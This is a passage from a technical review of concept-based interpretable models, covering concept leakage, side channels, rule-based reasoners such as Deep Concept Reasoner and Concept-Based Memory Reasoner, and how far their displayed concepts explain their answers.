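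The term is broader than "reasoning shortcut" because it also covers cases where the program is faulty or incomplete. In these cases the true symbols give a wrong answer, so training rewards false ones.

Stein and colleagues checked Scallop's symbols in the cases that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted system did not. The symbols were right in 16% of these cases for leaves, 14% for questions about scenes of simple objects, and none for family relationships described in stories. Human judges assessed the leaf symbols, and most disagreed with Scallop about edges and shapes. The judges hardly agreed with one another about texture, so the photographs may not show it at all.

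These percentages don't describe all of Scallop's correct answers, because the selection favours inputs that are ambiguous or that the program handles badly. They also don't show how often the prompted system reaches right answers from wrong symbols, as it can when Gemini misjudges the size of an object that the program never uses. But prompting doesn't adjust the symbols to fit the answers, and that adjustment causes hallucination in Scallop. A developer could reintroduce some of it by rewording the prompt until more answers came out right.

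The prompted system's mistake on the leaf may be better for interpretability than Scallop's correct answer. When a plausible symbol leads to the wrong species, the developer can see that the decision tree needs features a photograph doesn't show, a problem that Scallop's correct answer hides.

Stein and colleagues wrote the programs for these tasks or took them from earlier work. They say the main unsolved problem is getting a model to find both the symbols and the program. A model that did both could adapt the program to its own mistakes in identifying the symbols, much as jointly trained concepts and rules can be wrong together.

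### What pre-training already provides

Stein and colleagues' results on the whole favor pretrained models. The best prompted system beat the best trained one by 39 points on family relationships and 15 on the scenes of objects. It lost by 11 points on sums of handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on leaves, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Small changes to the images also affected prompted models less. Adding 3% noise lowered the trained system's score on the formulas by 21 points and the prompted system's by 6. The strongest models in the comparison were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are old by late 2026.

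It is reasonable to expect pretrained models to help, because a network trained on millions of captioned pictures has already had to separate red things from round things and people from traffic lights. An encoder trained on "stop" and "go" may never need to. *Concepts Worth Having* tested how much of this structure is present without using text. For each concept, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the concept's value for a new image from labelled images nearby in CLIP's vector space. It also estimates the prediction's uncertainty, which the developer can use to decide which concepts to label next.

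The table gives concept AUC in percent. The first column shows the best of three pipelines that rely on automatic labels or scores, and the second shows the result with about 340 images labelled by people.

| Dataset | Best automatic pipeline | CLIP's vectors, about 340 labelled images | Standard model, all images labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple objects | 72 | 95 | 99 |
| Celebrities | 68 | 82 | 93 |
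| Skin lesions | 57 | 88 | 91 |
| Birds | 91 | 92 | 97 |

On the simple objects, 340 images are less than 1% of the training set. CLIP's vectors evidently distinguish the shapes and colours quite well, even though matching them against the words "red" or "sphere" works badly. The same seems to be true of skin lesions, where the automatic labels were close to useless. The confidence of these concepts was also far more reliable, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the automatic pipelines.

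These 2026 measurements cover CLIP and Grounding DINO, which are much weaker than the best current models. Debole and colleagues think larger models might label concepts better, but left them out because such pipelines rarely use them, given their cost. Everyday objects in ordinary photographs are probably the easiest case for larger models to label. For skin lesions or unusual camera images, a developer would need to check the labels against an expert's, and the table suggests that a few hundred expert labels may improve the concepts more than a better prompt would.

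## Concept scores that carry more than the concept

An encoder can detect every named concept correctly and still mislead the user. Most encoders pass on *soft* concepts, which are scores between 0 and 1, whereas a *hard* concept is either true or false. The answer layer can use differences between scores that are unrelated to whether the concept is present. *Leakage* is information in a concept's score, beyond the named concept itself, that the answer comes to depend on. A developer with concept labels can find the errors in a reasoning shortcut, where the concepts are wrong, but a leaking model can match every label.

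### A worked example

Suppose a model has to tell gulls from crows, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "has a beak".

| | Gulls | Crows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a beak | yes | yes |
| Encoder's score | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Concept shown to the user (cut-off 0.5) | yes | yes |
| Answer (gull if the score is above 0.8) | gull | crow |

The concept accuracy is 100%. A model that received only the truth value would be right half the time, because both species have beaks. A model that receives the score and applies a cut-off at 0.8 is always right. Its explanation is "has a beak, therefore gull" for a gull and "has a beak, therefore crow" for a crow.

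The leaked information is the amount by which the score S reduces uncertainty about the answer Y for someone who already knows the concept's truth value C:

I(Y; S | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | S, C).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Someone who knows only that the bird has a beak faces two equally likely species, so H(Y | C) = 1 bit. Someone who also knows the score has no uncertainty left, so H(Y | S, C) = 0. The leak is 1 bit, which is all the information needed to identify the species.

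Calibration would fix this example, because the concept is always present and a well-calibrated encoder would give both species a score of 1. But calibration doesn't prevent leakage in general. Suppose the concept is instead "is on the ground", which is true of 90% of the gull photographs and 70% of the crow photographs. An encoder whose score depended only on the species could again output 0.9 for gulls and 0.7 for crows. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, and they would leak about 0.95 bits.

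### The first experiments

Early work linked leakage to joint training, in which the encoder learns from the answers as well as the concept labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that jointly trained models learn information about the answer before the concept layer. It concluded that independent training, in which the part that predicts the answer learns from the true concept values, might be the only schedule that works as intended. On this view, if the encoder is trained without the answers, nothing in its training pushes it to leak them.

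Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without such an incentive. They trained an encoder on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The truth values were useless for this, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

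The scores were useful because a network's score for a concept depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". All the images were on the "no" side, but at different distances, and those distances preserved some of the layout of the data. The direction in which the images varied most alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy, and both scores followed it fairly closely.

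Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Accuracy was 67% with the scores and 50.5% after they rounded the scores to true or false. When they left the 3s and 4s in the data, accuracy was 64% with the scores and 60% with the rounded scores. A model that recognized both digits perfectly and guessed on the other four fifths of the images should also get 60%.

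Mahinpei and colleagues also tested models with a concept list that was too short. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels and scores for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third, so no rule over the two truth values can exceed 75% accuracy. A jointly trained model got more than 90%. Each of its two scores predicted its own concept very well, but also predicted the missing one, with an AUC of about 0.75, where an unrelated score would get 0.5.

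### Measuring the leak

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate I(Y; S | C) by training two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concept values, and the other also receives the scores. Each classifier's error is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, and the leak is the first error minus the second. In the gull example, the first classifier can only give each species a probability of one half, for an error of 1 bit, and the second has an error of 0.

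They tested the method mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage, and the estimates generally rose and fell with it. But the estimates also depend on how well the two classifiers use their inputs. An estimate is too low if the second classifier fails to exploit the scores, and too high if the first makes poor use of the truth values. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

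Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the same definition but look for where leakage occurs. They first train a decision tree on the true concept values, splitting the data with yes-or-no questions until no further question helps. They then try to split each final group again using the *scores* of the concepts that formed it, with the same minimum group size. Any new split must come from leakage, and the information gained by the split measures that leakage.

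In one bird example, the available concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. Splitting on whether the score for "solid breast pattern" was below 70% could separate them, since red-headed woodpeckers tended to score higher. This leak is fairly easy to understand, because the score seems to reflect a visible difference in degree that the yes-or-no label leaves out. In a test with handwritten digits, one such split gained 0.23 bits and raised accuracy within its group from 45% to 58%. With a jointly trained encoder, the corresponding split gained 0.97 bits and raised accuracy to 81%. However, joint training gives the user less reason to think the score still measures the named property.

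Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores. *Concepts-task leakage* is how much more information a concept's score carries about the answer than its truth value does, as a share of the total uncertainty:

CTL = max(0, I(S; Y) − I(C; Y)) / H(Y).

In the gull example this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. *Interconcept leakage* is the corresponding excess of information that two concepts' scores carry about each other. Both leakage measures correctly stay near zero for models with hard concepts, but an older measure does not.

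Subtracting the two amounts can hide leakage. Suppose a concept's truth value carries 0.3 bits about the answer, and a poor encoder loses all of this but leaks 0.3 bits of other information about the answer. CTL is then zero, whereas the conditional measure I(Y; S | C) is at least 0.3 bits.

A low leakage score also doesn't show that the answer comes from the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed one such score, CTL, for four kinds of model. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and an energy-based variant scored 0.002. The variant scored lower because it predicts the answer directly from the image, so it doesn't rely on extra information leaking through its concepts.

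*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test for such a bypass. The developer shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer relate to the pictures or the answers, and retrains the model. If it still classifies well, the information must be reaching the answer by some other route. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in this test and a related one. The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues leaked strongly, because its answer layer uses information about the class contained in the exact concept scores.

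### Why training allows it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective. Concept supervision trains a variable to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, the variable could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

Their remedy adds a reverse penalty, so that the concept must also predict the variable. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the variable towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the gull example, both species have beaks, so training would pull their values towards the same number and shrink the difference between them. How far it shrinks depends on the weight of the penalty relative to the reward for right answers, and the two conflict whenever the leaked information is useful.

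Parisini and colleagues varied the conditions of training and found four causes of leakage:

- Weak concept supervision gives the encoder room to adjust its scores to suit the answers. Stronger supervision reduced the leak, though never to zero.
- Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, because they can hold more detail than a yes-or-no concept needs.
- Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
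- An answer layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9.

The last cause is a problem for interpretability, since people choose a simple answer layer so that they can read it. A weighted sum of truth values can't express a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts". If that is the correct rule, a jointly trained encoder can do part of the reasoning and pass the result through the scores. The answer layer's rule stays readable because some of the reasoning has moved into the encoder, which nobody can read.

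### Correcting concepts as a test

Interventions can also show whether the answer layer uses the concepts as a person would. The researcher takes test images with concept labels, corrects one concept after another, usually in random order, and plots answer accuracy after each correction. For a sound model, accuracy should rise to the level the answer layer achieves on true concept values.

In the gull example, the true value of "has a beak" is 1 for every bird. Correcting each score to 1 puts every bird above the 0.8 cut-off, so the model classifies every bird as a gull and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. This happens even though the correction only confirms what the display already showed.

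Parisini and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. They compared two models for computer-generated shapes, with six concepts and twelve possible answers. Both got every concept and every answer right, so ordinary concept and answer scores would not have distinguished them. But when the researchers set all six concepts to their true values, one model stayed perfect and the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. The two models differed only in how much weight the concept labels had in training.

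A researcher who intervenes on a concept also has to decide which number stands for "present". Almudévar and colleagues point out that many models pass on unbounded scores, for which a probability of 1 corresponds to infinity. The usual workaround, which goes back to Koh and colleagues, is to insert the 95th percentile of the model's own scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". If high scores carry leaked information, the intervention inserts that information along with the concept.

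According to Parisini and colleagues, a good curve doesn't rule out leakage. They also say that a falling curve always indicates it, which is a little too strong. If two concepts always appeared together in training, correcting only one gives the answer layer a combination that wasn't in its training data, and accuracy may drop even without leakage. Low accuracy after *all* the concepts have been corrected is better evidence of leakage, provided that the answer layer could have learned the task from the true values.

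A good intervention score does not rule out leakage, because developers can train a model to do well on this test. During training they replace some or all of the predicted concepts with true values and penalise wrong answers. This teaches the answer layer to respond sensibly to corrections, but it does not necessarily remove the leak. Suppose the beak concept has a second, unnamed number that is 1 for gulls and 0 for crows, and an intervention changes only the first number. Accuracy stays at 100% after the correction, but the second number, which leaks a full bit of information, still decides every answer. Parisini and colleagues found that some trained models that represent each concept by a vector leaked heavily and still got a perfect intervention score.

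### Does the score depend on the right part of the image?

A concept score can carry information from parts of the image unrelated to the concept. Researchers test for this with locality tests, in which they change an unrelated part of the input and check whether the score changes. For "wing pattern", they might alter the bird's tail or the branch it is sitting on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that standard models generally fail to respect locality.

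Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output, give similar evidence. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and none of the methods tried for "leg color" highlighted the leg. This was also true of the independently trained model, whose encoder was trained without species labels. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that a model can predict a feature of a part, such as bill length, without seeing the part, and that the bird's eye was often important instead.

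In the bird data, the species determines every concept label, so an encoder can rely on the head to predict concepts about other parts, as the earlier blurring test showed. Such an encoder has good concept accuracy, but its scores for wing concepts, for example, are likely to reflect how typical the bird looks of its species, which helps the answer layer but has little to do with wings.

Locality and leakage are separate properties. The woodpecker score could depend only on the breast and still leak, because it distinguishes degrees of a pattern that the label treats as one. A score that uses the wrong part of the image leaks nothing if the encoder rounds it to true or false and gets it right every time, but it will probably fail on a bird with an unusual combination of parts. Concepts such as "medium-sized" have no particular location, so the test for them can only use changes to the background.

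### Passing on only true or false

The obvious remedy is to round the scores. In the gull example, both scores become 1, so the leak disappears. It also disappeared when Lockhart and colleagues rounded the scores for the missing digits.

Rounding also discards real uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which every point in one of the two classes had a concept that was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept was the best predictor of the class. Using the scores gave 99.7% accuracy, while using rounded concepts gave 51.9%. As a compromise, they run the encoder many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, round the result each time, and pass on the share of "true" votes. This gave 95.2% accuracy on the ambiguous data and only 50.2% on the missing digits, so it preserved the uncertainty and removed the leak. But the share of votes is still a number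 between 0 and 1, and it could leak information for images close to the boundary.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo report how much hard concepts reduce accuracy on more realistic tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. All the concept models use the same type of answer layer, which learns logical formulas.

| Task | Hard concepts | Scores, sequential training | Scores, joint training | Ordinary network |
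| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, from measurements such as thickness and width | 46 | 52 | 98 | 100 |
| Birds, with 45 of 112 concepts | 56 | 65 | 72 | 84 |
| Survival in intensive care | 83 | 83 | 84 | 93 |

The accuracy lost ranges from almost none to more than half, depending on how much the concepts reveal about the answer. Thickness and width can't identify most digits, so the 98% in the first row must come largely from leakage. That model also predicted the concepts less accurately than the one with hard values (83% compared with 90%). A user who chose it for its digit accuracy would be getting an ordinary digit classifier that displays measurements beside its answer.

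Even hard concept values can predict a label when the concepts have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by random cuts through the space of digit images. With 100 of these concepts, a model predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy from hard values and 92% from scores. The 78% isn't leakage under the definition above, because the concepts' true values already carry that information. But as with random vocabularies, good accuracy isn't evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

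Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest that leaks can help improve the concept list. If scores predict the answer much better than hard values do, the list is probably missing something, and an expert can look for a concept to add or split in two.

### The case for leakage

The list of concepts may remain incomplete, with nobody able to extend it. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. A jointly trained model may encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. If a clinician then corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons that have nothing to do with grade. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no further annotations are available, the task isn't suitable for a concept-based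 model.

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) starts from the same problem but concludes that avoiding leakage altogether would make these models unsuitable for most real tasks. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. For example, a model that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" can't do well from its concepts alone. Users are unlikely to accept a large loss of accuracy, so a practical model needs some way to use information outside its concepts.

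The paper therefore tries to define a harmless, or *benign*, kind of leakage, which meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the additional information to cover what the concepts leave out about the answer. *Localisation* requires the information about each concept to sit in the part of the representation that an intervention changes, so that a correction replaces the concept without changing anything else. To encourage both, the developer adds a training term that penalises wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values. Under certain assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. For localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that networks prefer simple solutions, and that leaving each concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

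The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 concepts in the bird data. The leaky model had 500 unnamed numbers in addition to its 22 concept scores. The comparison model was an independently trained bottleneck.

| | Leaky model | Independent model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The leaky model also improved when the researcher corrected its concepts. Its answer layer gave the largest weights to mostly the same inputs as the independent model's. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the independent model. Without the additional training term, the overlap was only 2.0.

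These results show that leakage doesn't *necessarily* ruin interventions or concept accuracy. The evidence from weights is less convincing, because five large weights can matter less than 500 small ones combined, and the comparison doesn't measure how much the unnamed numbers contribute to an answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but replies that an incomplete concept list limits every model in the same way. This reply seems to confuse explaining a bird's species with explaining a model's output. An incomplete list prevents any model from explaining why a bird belongs to its species, but a model without leakage can still explain its own output. Even when the independent model names the wrong species, its concept values and weights fully account for the mistake. In the leaky model, they account for only part of the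 answer, whether it is right or wrong.

The paper also argues that the charge of being "less interpretable" is unfalsifiable because critics rarely define interpretability. But Barbiero and colleagues' earlier definition does give a test, which a model passes if a user who reasons from the translated concepts reaches the model's answer. A leaky model fails whenever the unnamed information changes the answer, so the defence gives up the bottleneck premise to gain accuracy. Finally, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful, and that human experts often give only partial ones. This is reasonable as long as the display makes clear that the explanation is partial, since the concepts may have contributed to the answer without fully accounting for it.

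Corrections are also less safe than the conditions for benign leakage suggested. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The answer layer learns to combine the predicted concepts, including their typical mistakes, with the unnamed information. A correction changes only the concept, and the layer may respond badly to the new combination.

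They then trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model's average error was at some point higher than before any correction. A second training term, which penalises any single correction that increases the error, reduced this to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. Most of the increases were tiny, so the problem is less serious than the 91.2% figure suggests. Still, a user shown 50 concepts will probably correct only two or three, and training based only on the fully corrected model does not ensure that so few corrections will help.

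## Reasoning done by a second neural network

A leaking concept score gives the answer layer extra information through a single number. Many newer models can pass much more, because they represent each concept by a whole vector, connect the input to the answer by a separate path, or let a second network choose the rule. Such a model can display accurate concepts and readable rules even though something else determines the answer.

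| Design | What the user sees | What determines the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A neural classifier reads concept embeddings | Truth values of the concepts | A network that reads the vectors behind them |
| A side channel adds input features | Concepts with weights or rules | The concepts and some unnamed features |
| The rules act only in training | Concepts and rules | A network that no longer uses the rules |
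| A network writes or picks a rule for each input | One rule, which the model executes | The rule and the network that chose it |
| A language model reasons or translates | An argument or logical formulas | The language model, or a solver that relies on its translation |

### Two frames with the same concepts

Debot and Marra (2025) describe several of these designs in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. One is the *concept embedding model*. For each concept, its encoder computes a probability p and two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and then mixes the vectors:

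ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

A neural network reads the mixed vectors of all the concepts and outputs the answer. The user sees only the probabilities.

Both vectors depend on the image, so two images can have different vectors for the same concept even when p is exactly 1 for each image. Suppose two dashcam frames each show a pedestrian and no red light, but the pedestrian is stepping off the kerb in frame A and waiting at a bus stop in frame B.

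| | Frame A | Frame B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | yes (p = 1) | yes (p = 1) |
| Red light | no (p = 0) | no (p = 0) |
| Vector for "pedestrian" | (1, 0.9) | (1, −0.9) |
| Sum of its two numbers | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Answer (stop if the sum is above 1) | stop | go |

Driving on is sensible in frame B, and the model probably drives better as a result. But the display is the same for both frames, so a reader can't tell from it why the answers differ. Rounding the scores removes leakage from a single number, but it changes nothing here because the scores are already 0 and 1.

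Replacing the neural classifier with a decision tree over the vectors doesn't help either. A rule such as "stop if the second number is above zero" is easy to follow, but nobody knows what the second number stands for.

### Side channels

A *side channel* carries input information to the answer without passing it through the named concepts. Suppose a driving model adds up evidence for stopping the car. The named concept "pedestrian" contributes +2, and an unnamed feature of the image contributes −3. The total is −1, so the car drives on, although the only named concept in the sum favored stopping.

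Debot and Marra describe an extreme case in which the unnamed feature encodes the answer, so a linear layer on top can ignore the concepts. The layer's weights are readable, but they show only that the answer depends on the unnamed feature.

Models use side channels partly because their concept lists are incomplete. Debot and Marra point out that even when the list is complete, a side channel, like leakage, can make up for an answer layer that is too simple for the task. For example, if the task is the XOR of two concepts, the side channel can carry "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first", and a linear layer can compute the XOR by adding them.

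To measure this dependence, Debot and Marra replace the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the input. Their *sidechannel independence score* is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same. They tested five kinds of model on celebrity photographs and digit addition. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even in digit addition, where the digits determine the sum and some models had answer layers flexible enough to compute it.

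They then added a training term that penalises differences between the predictions with and without the side channel. On digit addition, the models with flexible answer layers became accurate without relying on the side channel. For models limited to a linear step, less reliance on it meant lower accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, a linear model's accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. For predicting whether a person looks young, its largest weights moved from unnamed features to concepts such as "grey hair".

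A simpler remedy is to switch the side channel off at random during training, so the model learns to predict without it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this and also lets the user turn the channel off at prediction time. While the channel is on, correcting a concept does not change the channel, so the correction may be too weak to change the answer. Debot and Marra found that random switching increased independence less than their own penalty did.

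### Rules that act only in training

The semantic loss, introduced earlier, penalises a network during training when its outputs break the rules. Suppose the driving network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9, "pedestrian" 0.2 and "stop" 0.4, all independently. The rule requires a stop with probability 0.92, so the outputs satisfy it with probability

0.92 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.416,

and the penalty is −ln 0.416, or about 0.88. In training, this penalty would push the "stop" output up. At prediction time nothing computes it, and the network reports "red light, no pedestrian, go". A user who sees the traffic rule next to this output is looking at a rule that the model has just broken.

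A network with a low penalty on its training images followed the rules on those images, and it may well follow them on similar ones. The developer can also apply the rules to the predicted concepts at prediction time, and either raise an alarm when the result differs from the network's answer or use the rules' answer instead, in which case the rules again determine the output.

*CLMN* (Yang, 2025) combines concept embeddings with rules used only in training. It judges the sentiment of restaurant reviews using concepts such as food, service and noise. A pretrained language network, such as BERT, turns the review into features, and a classifier takes these features and the concept embeddings as input. Another layer produces the rules, and training penalises their wrong answers too, but their output doesn't appear in the formula for the final answer.

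The table shows results with BERT, in percent. BERT without any concepts or rules scored 69.5.

| Training | Concepts right | Rules alone right | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept labels and rule training | 85.9 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| Concept labels only | 87.3 | 19.6 | 69.6 |
| Rule training only | 26.5 | 67.3 | 67.5 |

Without rule training, the rules were right for fewer than one review in five, but the final answers were slightly better. The rules therefore contributed nothing measurable to the final answers.

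In the last row, the model got about three quarters of the concepts wrong, but its rules were no less accurate. The published formula may explain this, because it combines the outputs of two networks that take the embeddings as input and doesn't include the concepts' truth values. The two networks can apparently classify the review without the named concepts, so the rules' accuracy isn't evidence that anyone could reason from those concepts to the answer.

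Yang takes the 3.9-point gap in accuracy between the rules and the final answer in the first row as a sign that the concepts can't fully explain some answers. But the gap is only the minimum rate at which the two disagree. Classifiers with accuracies of 65.4% and 69.3% must disagree on at least 3.9% of the reviews, but they could disagree on as many as 65%.

### Deep Concept Reasoner: a new rule for every input

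In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) proposed a model that keeps the embeddings but makes a rule responsible for the final step. Their Deep Concept Reasoner works as follows for the answer "stop":

1. The encoder gives each concept a truth value and an embedding.
2. A *relevance* network reads each embedding and decides whether the concept belongs in the rule.
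3. A *role* network reads each embedding and decides whether the rule requires the concept to be present or absent.
4. The model joins the relevant conditions with "and", and evaluates the result on the truth values alone.

With cᵢ for the truth value of concept i, rᵢ for its relevance and sᵢ for its role, the answer is

y = AND over all i of (not rᵢ, or sᵢ = cᵢ).

An irrelevant concept makes its bracket true, so it has no effect on the result. In practice, all the values lie between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smallest value, and "or" takes the largest.

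Suppose frames A and B have the same concept values, with a pedestrian and no red light. For frame A, the networks choose "pedestrian" as the only relevant concept, so the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian" and the car stops. For frame B, they choose "red light" instead, so the rule is "stop if there is a red light" and the car drives on. The model did execute both rules, but someone who had seen only the explanation for frame A would have expected the car to stop in frame B too.

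The networks can produce any answer from any truth values. If "red light" is false and is the only relevant concept, the role network can produce "go" with the rule "stop if there is a red light", or "stop" with the rule "stop if there is no red light". A driver would be suspicious of the second rule, but Debot and Marra describe a case that is harder to notice. Suppose five concepts are all true and the rule requires all five. The user can't tell why the model didn't require just two of them, or none, since each of these rules gives the same answer. A rule that requires none is always true, so the network that wrote it determines the answer.

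Without digit labels or a rule for addition, the model correctly added 97.4% of digit pairs. Systems that were given the correct rules, including DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. The rules the model learned were also correct. For example, its rule for a sum of 17 required a 9 and an 8, in either order.

In another experiment, Barbiero and colleagues trained models on one set of facial attributes and tested them on a partly different set. Interpretable models that used only truth values did little better than guessing, while Deep Concept Reasoner still worked. They explain that the embeddings hold more information than the truth values about how the old and new concepts are related. That information can affect the answer only through the choice of rule, so some of the model's accuracy comes from the part that the user can't inspect.

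To describe the whole model, they join the rules from all the training examples with "or". In the driving example this gives "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", which looks exactly like the correct rule. But this rule predicts a stop for frame B, where the model drove on. They acknowledge that such summaries may not match the model's exact reasoning.

### Concept-Based Memory Reasoner: a fixed rulebook

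*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) restricts the neural network to selecting from learned rules. The model learns a rulebook with a fixed number of rules. Each rule requires some concepts to be present and others to be absent, and ignores the rest. For each input, a neural *selector* gives every rule a probability, and the model evaluates the rules on the concepts. A user can read the entire rulebook before the model makes any predictions.

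Debot and colleagues prove that the selector can still make the model match any yes-or-no classifier with only three rules, whatever the concepts mean. The rules are "always true", "all concepts are present" and "all concepts are absent". The selector picks the first to answer "yes", and one of the other two that is false to answer "no". They accept that the selector would then be "a proxy for y". To avoid this, they add a training term that pulls each rule towards the concept values of the positive examples it covers.

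The table compares three models that use hard concepts with an ordinary network that has no concepts. The numbers are accuracy percentages, except for birds, where they are AUC scores (guessing gives 50).

| Task | Decision tree on the concepts | Deep Concept Reasoner | Memory Reasoner | Ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit addition | 97 | 91 | 97 | 83 |
| Digit addition without the concepts 0 and 1 | 78 | 92 | 95 | 83 |
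| Celebrities | 50 | 36 | 63 | 65 |
| Birds | 52 | 50 | 60 | 64 |
| Restaurant reviews | 83 | 67 | 85 | 89 |

We can roughly calculate the selector's contribution from the second row. Without concepts for 0 and 1, truth values can't distinguish these two digits. They determine the sum for the 64% of pairs that contain neither digit. For the other 36%, the best guess is right half the time, so no fixed rule over the truth values can exceed about 82% accuracy. The Memory Reasoner got 95%, so at least 13 points must have come from the selector, which sees the image.

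The rulebook makes it possible to prove properties that hold whichever rule the selector picks, which Deep Concept Reasoner doesn't allow. For example, if the rulebook for "go" contains two rules, "no pedestrian" and "no pedestrian and no red light", then the model can never predict "go" when it detects a pedestrian.

| Concepts present | Under the first rule | Under the second rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
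| Neither | go | go |
| Red light only | go | stop |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop |
| Both | stop | stop |

A program can check every row and prove that the car never drives on when the "pedestrian" concept is active, but it can't prove the same for red lights, because there the outcome depends on the selector. Debot and colleagues verified properties of this kind in trained models. For example, with 12 facial concepts, their model could never predict "wavy hair" for someone it had classified as bald. They also report that the model learned all the correct rules in every run on digit addition.

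How a developer sets up the task affects what can be proved. If the model learned rules for "stop" instead, the natural rulebook would be "pedestrian" and "red light". When only a pedestrian is present, the selector could pick "red light", find it false and drive on. A guarantee that the car always stops for pedestrians would require every rule in the book to be true whenever there is one. It is much easier to guarantee the absence of "go", since each rule for "go" can contain "no pedestrian". (Either proof is about the concept, so it protects real people only if the encoder recognises them.)

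*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the design by learning rules that derive some concepts from others, in addition to the rules that derive the answer. A verifier can check both kinds of rule together, for example to test whether "black wings" always excludes both "white wings" and the answer "pigeon".

Debot and Marra treat the selector as a side channel and remove it by applying all the rules at once, answering "yes" if any of them is true. On digit addition, the Memory Reasoner was then either accurate or independent of its selector, but not both. This seems to conflict with the 2024 results, in which it found correct rules, perhaps because the later experiments switched off the training term that pulls rules towards the data. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree and let the model learn three more, it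 reached nearly perfect accuracy and independence, which shows that good rules for a task can exist even when ordinary training doesn't find them.

### Language models as reasoners and translators

A language model can read a list of concepts and write out an argument and an answer. Even if the argument cites rules, no program executes them. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested language models on legal reasoning by giving them premises and hypotheses in formal logic. Their conclusions still differed from those of Z3, a *solver* (a program that derives only what follows from the formulas). Z3 reached fewer definite conclusions, often finding that the premises neither proved nor disproved the hypothesis.

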